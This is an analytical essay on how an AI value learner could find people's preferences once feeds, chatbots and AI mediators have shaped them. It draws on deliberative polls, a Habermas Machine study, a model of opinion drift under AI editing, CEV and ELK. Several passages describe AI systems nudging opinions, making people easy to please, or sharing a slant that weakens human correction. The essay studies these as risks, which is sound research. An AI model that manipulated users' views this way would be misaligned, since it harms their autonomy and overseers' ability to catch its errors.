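Deliberation could help where withdrawal falls short, by prompting people to reconsider views they would otherwise have kept, but its effects may not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the Dallas participants again ten months later. They combined each person's answers on the 26 most divisive proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

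| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |

Average policy views mostly moved back towards where they had started, and the long-term effects on them seemed to disappear when participants were compared with the control group. The weekend did affect how participants voted a year later, relative to the control group, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to greater political engagement.

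They don't think the reversion undermines deliberative polling, because its purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and media. That is a reasonable defence of a one-off consultation, but a value learner may act on the answer for years. If Ana says 10 at the end of the weekend and wants 12 again by the following summer, the learner has to choose between her considered answer and her current one. It can't tell from the change alone whether the effects of deliberation wore off or the feed influenced her again.

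Her 10 is also hard to interpret. It is closer than 12 to the 8 she would have wanted without the feed, but deliberation changes the minds of people who never used the feed too. Suppose organisers ran the same event for Ana and for Beth, who is identical except that she never used the feed.

| | Before deliberation | After, if earlier exposure stops mattering | After, if deliberation takes 2 items off everyone's answer |
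|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Beth | 8 | 10 | 6 |

If both women end at 10, the feed no longer affects the answer, and a value learner has some reason to trust that answer. If Beth ends at 6, the whole gap of 4 items remains. Ana ends at 10 in both cases, so organisers can't distinguish them with a panel made up only of feed users. They would need to include people from a holdout group, even though the feed could have influenced that group through other people.

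### Judging without help

Taking AI away might also leave someone less capable than if she had never used it. The evidence concerns professional skill, most clearly in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and some clinics use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, who examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it.

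The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The drop was 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Nobody randomised the doctors or patients, so a change in the kind of patients or the time of year could account for some of the drop. The review found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss.

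AI can also leave people with better skills. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

Unlike finding an adenoma, deciding how much politics to read may have no right answer, but it still depends on skills such as remembering relevant facts and thinking of objections. If Ana has let a chatbot do these things for three years, she may be out of practice, and her judgement in the first week without it may be neither her influenced judgement nor her uninfluenced one. A longer break would give her time to regain these skills, but it would also be harder to keep her away from AI for that long.

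### Keeping AI out

Organisers can watch people in a hotel for a weekend, but over a month at home, a panel member would have to avoid ranked feeds, chatbots, the AI summaries above search results and the autocomplete in her email, and somebody would have to check that she did. Checking worked in the X experiment because it involved only one setting on one site. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded which feed they were using, and 89% of them were using the one they had been assigned.

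In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had paid people online for written answers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. The figure was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed them. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

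Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. The true share may be higher, because some participants may not have admitted their use. But these participants are paid and have a reason to finish quickly, while members of a deliberative panel might care more about giving their own view.

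The usual precautions don't reliably stop participants from using AI. Researchers tell participants not to use it, or disable copying and pasting, but a participant can still read a chatbot's answer on her phone and type it in. The most common warning signs are a machine-like style and a fast response, and a careful user can avoid both. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably separate human answers from AI-assisted ones in this kind of research, and they cite a 2025 paper by Westwood showing that AI-generated responses can pass standard quality checks.

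Asking for spoken answers in a supervised room would remove the easiest ways to cheat, but it wouldn't reveal whether someone had asked a chatbot about the topic the night before. The people most likely to break the rule against using AI may be those whom AI has influenced most, as with people who refuse to join a holdout group.

### The influence of a briefing

Organisers heavily influence even an AI-free panel, because they choose the questions, the arguments in the booklet and the experts. Their choice of topics can change what effect deliberation appears to have. In Dallas, participants' scores moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four issues, so an event about the economy alone would have made deliberation look like a conservative influence.

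More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This suggests that moderators did not blatantly steer the groups, but people are bad at noticing subtle influence. In the picture-guessing experiment with a chatbot, hardly anyone noticed the pattern in the words they were picking up.

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a trial in Finland that provides better evidence about moderators. Researchers randomly assigned people to deliberate in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on a Stanford platform with automated moderation. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups, so a human moderator's presence doesn't seem to explain the shifts, although the briefing and the choice of topic still could.

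Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier polls that tested the parts separately, people who received information without a discussion changed their opinions little or not at all. This suggests that the booklet has less influence than it seemed to, and that the other participants have more. Ana's answer could depend on which dozen people she sat with, most of whom would also have spent years using feeds and chatbots. Whoever wrote the booklet probably looked things up with the same tools.

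Banning AI can also take away true information. Allcott and colleagues measured a fall in news knowledge, and *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* found the same pattern when people deactivated Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election. Removing only the ranking has mixed effects. In Meta's experiment, people with newest-first feeds saw more content from untrustworthy sources, while on X the ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the newest-first one.

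Suppose a chatbot has correctly told Ana that the council may not spend its road budget on schools. Organisers can't make her forget this, and they shouldn't want to. But if she hadn't yet asked, the ban would stop her from asking the chatbot, and her judgement would be less influenced but worse informed. The briefing booklet is supposed to fill such gaps, but its writers have to guess in advance what each person will need to know.

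### Letting AI mediate

Some researchers would rather use AI in deliberation than withdraw it. The position paper *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should help gather people's views, prompt them to reflect, organise their exchanges and summarise the results, while people still reach the conclusions themselves.

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments testing the system with 5,734 people in the UK.

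Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the leading statements. The members rank these statements and write criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to produce revised statements for another vote.

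In 75 groups, the researchers trained one member as a mediator and offered that person a bonus for popular statements. People preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so this doesn't show that people would prefer the machine's statements to a professional's.

The process also changed opinions. In the first of three main sets of groups, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people only read one another's paragraphs, with no mediator, agreement didn't increase. Minorities still influenced the statements. They made up 29% of a divided group on average and had a weight of about 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

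Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. After deliberating, 75% wanted to reduce the prison population, up from 60%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike most such assemblies, this one had no expert testimony, and the machine does not check facts.

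A value learner needs to know whether the machine caused people to move in a particular direction. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups whose statements leaned further to one side also moved further to that side, and found no clear relationship. But this check compares groups, so it could miss a slant they all shared. They also found similar convergence in the rounds that human mediators won, which suggests that private mediation brings people together whoever does it. If so, AI's main contribution is speed, since the machine writes a statement in seconds. Its designers think the method could eventually serve groups of hundreds.

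Because the machine is designed to maximise approval, it might change people's views instead of fitting them, like the systems in the first section. This is less likely because its predictions start from what people wrote before seeing any statement. However, it learned to make these predictions from ratings that earlier participants gave after reading its drafts.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews other objections. Volpe argues that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation. A recurring complaint is that people can endorse a statement without being able to trace how the system used their words or contest the result. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* adds that the model may be worse at predicting the votes of people who don't write in standard English, which would give them less say without their knowing it.

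Later work gives reason to be cautious about AI mediators, because they may change what people say. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts on disputed topics while preserving their meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinions in the posts. One model, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism.

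Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled what happens when people keep responding to edited versions of one another's views. Let x be a person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI moves each opinion it passes on towards a point ν that it treats as neutral:

f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

Values of m closer to 1 mean lighter editing. In each round, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion (weight λ) and the edited opinions of others (weight 1 − λ).

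Suppose everyone on a panel starts at 50, the AI's neutral point is 80, m is 0.9 and λ is 0.2. A single edit turns 50 into 53, which few people would notice. But the panel's opinions rise to 52.4 after one round and 54.1 after two, and they settle at about 58.6. The total shift is nearly three times the size of the first edit, and the AI caused all of it, since everyone started with the same opinion. The shift could be smaller in a real deliberation, which might last only two or three rounds, and people might correct an edit that misrepresented them, as the Habermas Machine lets them do.

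AI can also influence a deliberation less visibly. Software on the Stanford platform, which had hosted more than 30,000 participants by the end of 2025, privately prompts quiet people to speak and sometimes suggests arguments that the group has neglected. This might make a discussion fairer, but it also affects which arguments people hear.

Organisers could look for a mediator's influence by giving similar panels different mediators and comparing their conclusions, as the Finnish trial did with moderators. At least one panel would have to deliberate without AI, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different developers had largely similar slants. Even if each panel used a different model, all the panels could shift in the same direction and appear to confirm one another.

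## What people would conclude under ideal conditions

A real panel is limited to a weekend, a booklet and the people who turned up. A value learner could instead defer to a hypothetical Ana who has the facts she lacks, all the time she needs and a clearer head. Her answer is an idealised judgement, which somebody has to work out because nobody can interview her. It is attractive as a baseline because if the feed misled Ana, a better-informed Ana should notice and correct for it, even if nobody else knows what the feed did.

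### Ideal observers and better-informed selves

The idea comes from moral philosophy, where Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture them all vividly, and is impartial and consistent, but is otherwise an ordinary person. Because the observer is nobody in particular, Ana's feed can't influence the verdict. The drawback is that Ana can't influence it either. The observer could judge whether a newspaper wrongs its readers by hiding the council's mistakes, but would have little basis for deciding whether Ana should get 8 political items or 12.

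Full-information accounts define what is good for a particular person by what she would want if she knew everything relevant. In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind without anyone pressing a view on her. The desires that survive count as rational. Someone who dreads dogs because one bit her in childhood might lose the dread by dwelling on how few dogs bite. But a desire's origin doesn't affect whether it passes, so Ana's taste for politics would pass if the feed had ingrained it deeply enough.

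In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the better-informed self acts as an adviser. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on this view clear fluids are good for him. Asking for advice also avoids an absurd result in Ana's case. A fully informed Ana would already know the news and might want none of it for herself, but she could still recommend some to the actual Ana.

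The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of these theories have overlooked that idealisation can play very different roles. Brandt uses it to filter the desires a person already has, while Railton uses it to construct an idealised version of the person, who may want quite different things for her actual self.

### Extrapolating everyone's wishes

The best-known version for AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him, and it takes only a small extrapolation to say that he really wants box B.

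In the full procedure, an AI with detailed knowledge of the minds of everyone alive would predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish they were, and had matured together. The third condition can remove a desire. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. The AI finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that without the hatred he would be horrified by the plan. It therefore leaves the killing out of its prediction of what Fred would want.

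In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Three things should make it hesitate: "spread," when a person's extrapolated wish is unpredictable; "muddle," when the wish contradicts itself; and "distance," when the wish would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If the predictions become too chaotic, the AI should consult a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

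The procedure's main output would be a decision about what should replace it. Yudkowsky called it an "initial dynamic", meant to be good enough to find out what procedure people would prefer. He expected to revise the procedure and warned that the essay was already partly out of date.

### One person, with unlimited time

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, starts from a single person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would find the goal. As the summary in *Formalizing value extrapolation* explains, the process takes a detailed computer model of a human brain, puts it in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopts the values it eventually settles on. The person inside could create pleasant surroundings and colleagues, and then think for as long as necessary.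 *Indirect decision theory* expresses the goal as a definition:

U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be after an idealised process of reflection

The AI chooses the action with the highest expected U. It only has to reason about the result of the process, not run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining a number as "how many primes are less than 2^(2^100)", which is an exact definition even though nobody could count the primes. Christiano claimed only that the proposal was the first precisely specified goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate way to control AI.

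In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu replaced the isolated brain model with a chain of people living real lives. Ana would choose who should decide for her next, by default herself tomorrow. That person would choose a successor, and so on, until someone understood enough to judge the distant future. The AI could improve a possible future's score by making the later people in it easy to please. To prevent this, people living in a different future would do the scoring.

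| Proposal | Starting person | Idealising steps | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | Nobody in particular | Knowledge of all non-moral facts, vivid imagination, impartiality | Approval or disapproval of an act |
| Cognitive psychotherapy | An actual person | Repeated, vivid attention to the relevant facts | The desires that survive |
| Better-informed adviser | An actual person | Full information and no errors of reasoning | What she would want her actual self to want |
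| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone alive | More knowledge, faster thought, self-improvement, growing up together | The wishes people share, including what should replace the procedure |
| Indirect normativity, 2012 | A computer model of one person | Unlimited time and computing power in isolation | A number for the AI to maximise |
| Indirect normativity, 2021 | One person living her life | A chain of successors, each chosen by the one before | The later people's evaluation of possible futures |

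### Whether one mind could hold every life

David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single person could be fully informed in the way these accounts need. To compare the lives open to her, Ana's better-informed self would have to know what it is like to live each one, and some lives depend on not knowing what others are like. An Ana who never used a ranked feed has no idea what using one is like, and someone who remembers ten years of scrolling through one can't experience life as that Ana would. Sobel considered letting the adviser forget each life before trying the next and recover all the memories at the end, but he doubted that a person who had just recovered them would be a reliable judge.

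A year later, Connie Rosati added that temperament and concerns affect how a life feels to the person living it, so no single set of traits would let someone appreciate every life. Even if someone could, she would have little in common with Ana, and it is unclear why Ana should defer to her.

These objections are strongest against the claim that full information reveals which whole life is best. They matter less for Ana's 20 news items. She might only need an accurate summary of last year's political stories, a record of which ones turned out to be important, and a month of reading fewer stories. A person can take that in, but an uninfluenced baseline requires comparing her life with the one she would have had without the feed, which is much harder.

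### Choosing between ideals

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a problem that would remain even if Ana could take in everything. She has many desires, habits and principles, some of which conflict, and no settled reward function stored in her brain. If she had one, idealisation would only need to correct her mistakes about how to satisfy it. On the view Carlsmith examines, the procedure instead has to make her values consistent, and the result determines what is good for her, so there is no independent answer to check it against.

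Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the procedure. One is to look for a procedure that can be justified by the facts alone, such as giving the person full information. But facts don't determine how much weight a principle should have against a strong intuition, or whether she judges better when calm or angry.

We could instead use the procedure Ana herself favours, but she may be torn between several or wrong about the one she prefers. She may also have learned what good thinking looks like from the feed or the chatbot. If she believes the way to settle a question is to ask a chatbot for both sides, her preferred procedure will include the chatbot.

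The remaining option is to use the procedure that a person's idealised self would favour, but this is circular. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would elect. Approval from the person a procedure produces doesn't justify the procedure, because brainwashing can produce approval too. Someone whom a machine had made to love paperclips might well describe the change as an insight.

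Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This self wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons no present-day human could understand, and explains them only by analogy with abstract jazz. It says Carlsmith would be making a terrible mistake if he created a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith has no way to tell whether it has seen something wonderful or lost touch with everything he cares about.

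### The same facts in a different order

In the opening table, Ana's idealised answer is 6 or 13, depending on the order in which she learns things. Suppose she has two things left to read, a study showing that most political stories in her feed repeat what she already knows, and a memoir by a campaigner who saved a library because enough residents followed the news every day.

| Reading order | Start | After the first | After the second |
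|---|---|---|---|
| Study, then memoir | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Memoir, then study | 12 | 13 | 13 |

Ana learns the same facts whether she reads the study or the memoir first, but the order changes what she concludes. If she reads the study first, she halves her number and then dismisses the memoir as one lucky case. If she reads the memoir first, she comes to see following politics as a duty. The study then makes no difference, because she no longer reads the news mainly to learn something new.

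The order in which Ana reads two pieces of evidence affects her conclusion because the first changes how she judges the second. Order would not matter if she were only working out what is true, since under the ordinary rules of probability, the chance that a claim is true given both pieces of evidence is the same whichever arrives first.

Commenters on *Formalizing value extrapolation* expected similar trouble in Christiano's protected setting. The person has to build their own surroundings from nothing, so early choices could affect all the later ones. They might create attractive companions and put off the moral question indefinitely. If they made copies of themselves to help, they would have to keep the whole group's values from drifting. Christiano also acknowledged that someone who discovered they existed only in a hypothetical situation might start to care more about hypothetical people,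 a change nobody would intend.

Yudkowsky accepts that small accidents, even a bird chirping outside the programmers' window, might affect humanity's future, and writes that if several good end points are possible, any of them will do. That may be a reasonable attitude towards a choice of futures, but it is less help to a value learner that has to decide whether to show Ana 6 or 13 political items tomorrow.

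### Deferring only where the procedures agree

Some people hope that the differences would disappear with enough reflection. A contributor to the discussion of *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* describes AI safety researchers who think it shouldn't matter who does the job if it is done properly. These researchers believe every good starting point leads to the same conclusions, but nobody has shown that this is true.

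A more modest reply is to defer only where many idealisation procedures agree. Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can safely call that a mistake. He concludes that it is better to treat these selves as advisers than as authorities, and that a person still has to choose which to follow.

Yudkowsky adds that it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably place great value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, an AI should stop people from destroying the world's cheesecake, but it shouldn't make anyone eat more of it.

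Ana's two idealised selves agree only that her feed should include some politics and some other content. One wants fewer political items than her present 12 and the other wants more, so a learner that acts only on agreement has no reason to change the number in either direction. If it leaves the number at 12, Ana keeps the influenced answer that idealisation was supposed to improve. This kind of caution preserves whatever is already in place, which may include the effects of the feed.

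Agreement across imagined deliberations can also be misleading. *Eliciting latent knowledge* considers having an AI imagine people deliberating in many different situations and treat the usual result as sound, on the theory that an unusual result may be a sign of manipulation. Christiano, Cotra and Xu note that this could fail if people thought clearly only in a narrow range of atmospheres and slowly lost their minds in all others. Most of the imagined situations would then drive them mad, so madness would look like the normal outcome of deliberation. They suggest giving extra weight to conditions like those in which humans have historically lived. They reject trusting a situation merely because it is the default, since the default could already include sophisticated systems manipulating people.

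A reader replying to Carlsmith objected to betting on agreement at all. Someone with few firm convictions loses little by deferring to the result of reflection, but someone with strong ones could lose something she thinks worth fighting for. The objection is fair for people in general, but it works less well when a feed has shaped their convictions. Bob is very sure about his conspiracy theories, so by this reasoning he has more to lose from reflection than most people, even though his certainty is an effect of what the system showed him.

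### When reflection would remove the feed's influence

All the proposals except Firth's start from people as they are now, who have used AI systems for years. Whether idealisation removes the systems' influence depends on what they changed in people.

False beliefs are the easiest case. Suppose the feed has left Ana 90% sure that her council is corrupt, while Beth, her double who never used the feed, puts the chance at 10%. Both then read a series of independent audits that find nothing wrong. A clean audit is three times as likely if the council is honest, so each one divides the odds of corruption by three.

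| Clean audits read | Ana, who trusts the auditors | Beth, who trusts the auditors | Ana, if the feed taught her that auditors lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 6 | 1.2% | 0.02% | 90% |

After six audits, the first two columns differ by about one percentage point instead of 80. The evidence has removed nearly all of the feed's influence on this belief, without anyone needing to know that the feed caused the original difference.

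In the last column, the feed also changed which evidence Ana thinks is worth hearing. She expects a clean audit whether or not the council is honest, so no number of audits will change her mind. An idealisation that gives her every true belief, as Railton's does, would fix this, because she would then believe that the auditors are honest. One that lets her reflect in her own way, like Christiano's, might not, because she could spend her unlimited time reading people who share her suspicion.

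Consulting copies of herself wouldn't necessarily help Ana. *Humans consulting HCH* describes a model of enlightened judgement in which a person can consult a machine that perfectly imitates her, the imitation can consult another such machine, and so on. This could help Ana break a long problem into manageable pieces, but every copy would start with her view of auditors.

A changed sense of what matters is harder still. Suppose Ana and Beth now agree on every fact about the council, but Ana still feels that a serious person should read about politics all day. No audit would show that she is wrong. If the study about repetition halves whatever number a reader starts with and the memoir adds one, both women's answers change, but Ana still wants more politics than Beth does, whichever order they both follow.

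Full information would include the history of Ana's preference, and learning that history might change her mind. Carlsmith gives the example of a woman who feels passionately about a cause but would drop it if she realised she had taken it up to impress a friend. Ana might react the same way if she learned that the feed kept showing her politics because anger kept her scrolling. Or she might be grateful that it made her pay attention to politics. Her reaction would depend on her current values, some of which may also have come from the feed.

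Carlsmith's example of a novel shows why this is hard to settle. The novel contains no false statements or errors of logic, but it reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about this effect considers it brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would consider it insight. Her conclusion under ideal conditions therefore depends on whether those conditions include reading the novel. To decide that without simply siding with her earlier or later self, we would need an account of legitimate influence, which the next section considers.

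Yudkowsky's third step, becoming more like the person one wishes to be, could help if Ana wishes she were less angry. It would make things worse if the feed had taught her to admire anger. Some people may not want to reflect at all. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* suggests that moral views depend heavily on people's surroundings and on competition for status, and worries about people whose situation makes them want to freeze their views. A procedure that respected that wish would preserve the influence that produced it.

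Even a baby that no AI has influenced would be a difficult starting point for the extrapolation. Yudkowsky points out that nothing in a six-month-old's mind directs it to grow into an ordinary adult. Genes and parents supply that direction. An extrapolation from the baby's mind alone might produce something we would hardly recognise as human, and if the procedure added an upbringing, somebody would have to choose one.

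A better test is to run the same procedure from several starting points, such as Ana today, Ana as she was in 2015, and Beth. If all three reached the same answer, the feed's influence on the starting point wouldn't matter to the result. Trying many procedures on today's Ana can't show this, because they would all start from views shaped by the same ten years of scrolling.

### Whoever runs the reflection

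Someone or something has to work out what the hypothetical person would conclude. Using a fixed process makes the goal uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, but the AI still acts on its estimate of what the process would output, and errors in that estimate can be mistaken for wisdom.

An exact definition of what a person would conclude doesn't guarantee that an AI can estimate it well. One commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* imagined replacing the brain scans in the definition with a scrambled code that identifies them uniquely. The definition would still be exact, but an AI that couldn't break the code would learn nothing about whether the person disapproves of torture. Ordinary brain scans might be nearly as hard to use. Others worried that the AI could influence the person inside the process if that person tried to predict the AI's behaviour. One commenter replied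 that the process should accept no input from the AI. Even then, someone with unlimited computing power would probably build their own AI systems to help them think.

A simulator with a slight slant could also defeat the test of running the simulation from several starting points. Suppose a language model simulates Ana's and Beth's reflection step by step. Ana starts out wanting 12 political items and Beth wants 8. At each step the model moves both of them 2% of the remaining way towards 15, only because its training left it with that tendency. After n steps, Ana wants 15 − 3 × 0.98ⁿ items and Beth wants 15 − 7 × 0.98ⁿ, so both numbers approach 15.

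| Simulated steps | Ana | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 14.6 | 14.1 |
| 200 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

The two women end up agreeing, just as they would if a good argument had convinced them both, but the simulator's influence has replaced the feed's. Longer reflection makes this worse, even though more time to think was one of the advantages of idealising. Comparing different simulators might not expose the problem, because they could share a slant, as AI mediators can.

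Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it and answer only yes or no. He recognises that the judge might reject a good result. Someone from 1800 would have found much of the America of 2000 appalling, including some of its moral progress. But if the judge approves every predicted outcome, the predictions go unchecked.

Yudkowsky recommends a much stricter limit for people helping one another. A friend shouldn't act on what Fred "would want" beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protests. He thinks an AI needs different precautions from a human helper. But today's chatbots are closer to the politician than to a perfect simulator, because they can easily tell a user what she would think on reflection, and she can't check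 whether they're right.

In *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a member of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, rejects using AI as a substitute for people's own moral deliberation. The writer would like AI to give people the time, space and safety to work out what they want, and to let them decide when and how AI takes part. Under this approach, a system that predicted 6 for Ana would offer her the study and the memoir and wait for her to decide, without changing her feed. She would then make the judgement herself, but an AI system would still have chosen what she read and in which order.

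## Is uninfluenced the right standard?

If an AI system chose what Ana read before she made up her mind, most of the baselines so far would count that as contamination. Her parents, school and newspaper also shaped what she wants, but nobody proposes removing their influence.

### Influence before AI

Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that people form their preferences by interacting with other people, institutions and tools. Large international surveys link people's values to how secure their lives were when they were young. The wording of a question can also affect preferences. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die, although the odds are the same. Some institutions shape preferences on purpose, such as schools that teach tolerance and health agencies that campaign against smoking.

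Social influence on people long predates AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* recounts that John Stuart Mill complained in 1859 of the "despotism of custom", which he thought could hold back whole civilisations for centuries.

Ana wants 12 political items in her feed, while Beth, her double who never used the feed, wants 8. Suppose both had a father who called politics a waste of time, and that with a different father Beth would want 13. No AI influenced Beth's answer, but it is further from 13 than Ana's is. The feed happens to have undone most of the father's influence on Ana, and a value learner that removed the feed's influence would restore his. Someone who thinks Beth's answer is more truly her own needs a reason other than the fact that no AI influenced it.

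We could try to remove the father's influence as well, but there is no obvious place to stop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that other people's influence is sometimes part of a preference. A parent's concern for a child responds to what the child wants and needs, so a concern that nobody else had influenced would not be concern for the child. People also reflect on their values in a language they learned from others.

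The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) distinguishes ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody achieves, from the basic kind that lets a person speak for herself. Any plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults, because equal political standing and protection from paternalism, among other things, depend on it. A standard that disqualified everyone who had used a search engine would exclude nearly all of those adults.

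AI influence can improve a person's judgement. If a chatbot teaches Ana to read the council's accounts, her views on local spending will change, and they will probably deserve more deference.

### What is different about AI

The best reply is that AI differs from parents and newspapers in ways that matter to a value learner. One difference is scale, since a few chatbots talk to a large share of the world's adults, while a parent influences a few children. This is a difference of degree, because a national broadcaster once reached most homes in a country, but its audience could at least compare it with other countries' broadcasters.

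Another difference is that a feed can learn what holds Ana's attention and target her individually. Nobody else sees what she saw, whereas a newspaper prints the same front page for everyone, so readers can discuss it and critics can complain about it. How much targeting adds to a feed's persuasive power is less clear, since the AI's advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments seemed to come from the volume of its arguments.

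The most important difference is that AI influence may share a source with the value learner. A value learner uses Ana's judgement partly to catch its own mistakes. Her father left her with some odd opinions, but they are unrelated to the learner's errors, so she will still object when the learner gets something wrong. If she formed her opinions by talking to a chatbot trained on similar data, perhaps by the same company, she may share the learner's errors and approve of them.

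This reply supports a narrower standard than "uninfluenced". The learner needs human judgement that is independent enough of AI systems like itself to correct them. A slant shared by most chatbots threatens that independence, but Ana's father doesn't, and neither does a chatbot that taught her a true fact about road budgets. Because independence is a property of evidence, we can't use it to decide whether a judgement is really Ana's or whether someone wronged her in producing it. Philosophers have other tools for those questions.

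### Wanting what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fox to question the idea that a fair society is one that satisfies people's wants. If people adjust their wants to what they can get, we can't use those wants to judge whether the arrangement is fair. The fox says he doesn't want the grapes, so someone who counted only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping them from him, even though he says this because he can't have them.

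Elster called this adaptive preference formation. It happens without the person noticing, unlike deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

Suppose the only newspaper covering Beth's council closed in 2012. She missed it at first, but now she says council news is dull. None of the 8 political items she wants are about the council. No AI caused this preference. A value learner that treated Beth as its uninfluenced baseline would never offer her council news, and her satisfaction score would not reflect what she was missing.

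But adapting to circumstances isn't always a defect. A sailor who moves inland and comes to love hiking hasn't necessarily deceived herself. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing.

A value learner could find out which kind of preference Beth has by showing her some good council reporting for a few weeks. If she reads it eagerly, she was probably indifferent because she had no good reporting to read. But showing her the reporting would influence her, so a learner that had to avoid influence could not run the test.

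### How a preference came about

John Christman proposed judging a preference by its history. Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) begins by accepting that "no person is self-made", so the task is to separate the influences that leave a preference one's own from those that don't. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the test in full. Slightly simplified, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

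- she did not resist the way it developed when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention
- nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance
- her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Of the 8 political items Ana has added since 2015, 4 came from the feed. Suppose the other 4 came from her work as a school governor. She sat through the budget meetings, noticed that she was becoming interested and was glad of it, so those items pass. She never saw how the feed chose its stories. If she had seen that it picked them because anger kept her scrolling, she might have closed the app, and then the feed's 4 items would fail. But if she wouldn't have minded and would have kept scrolling, they would pass too, provided that the feed hadn't weakened her ability to think about what it was doing.

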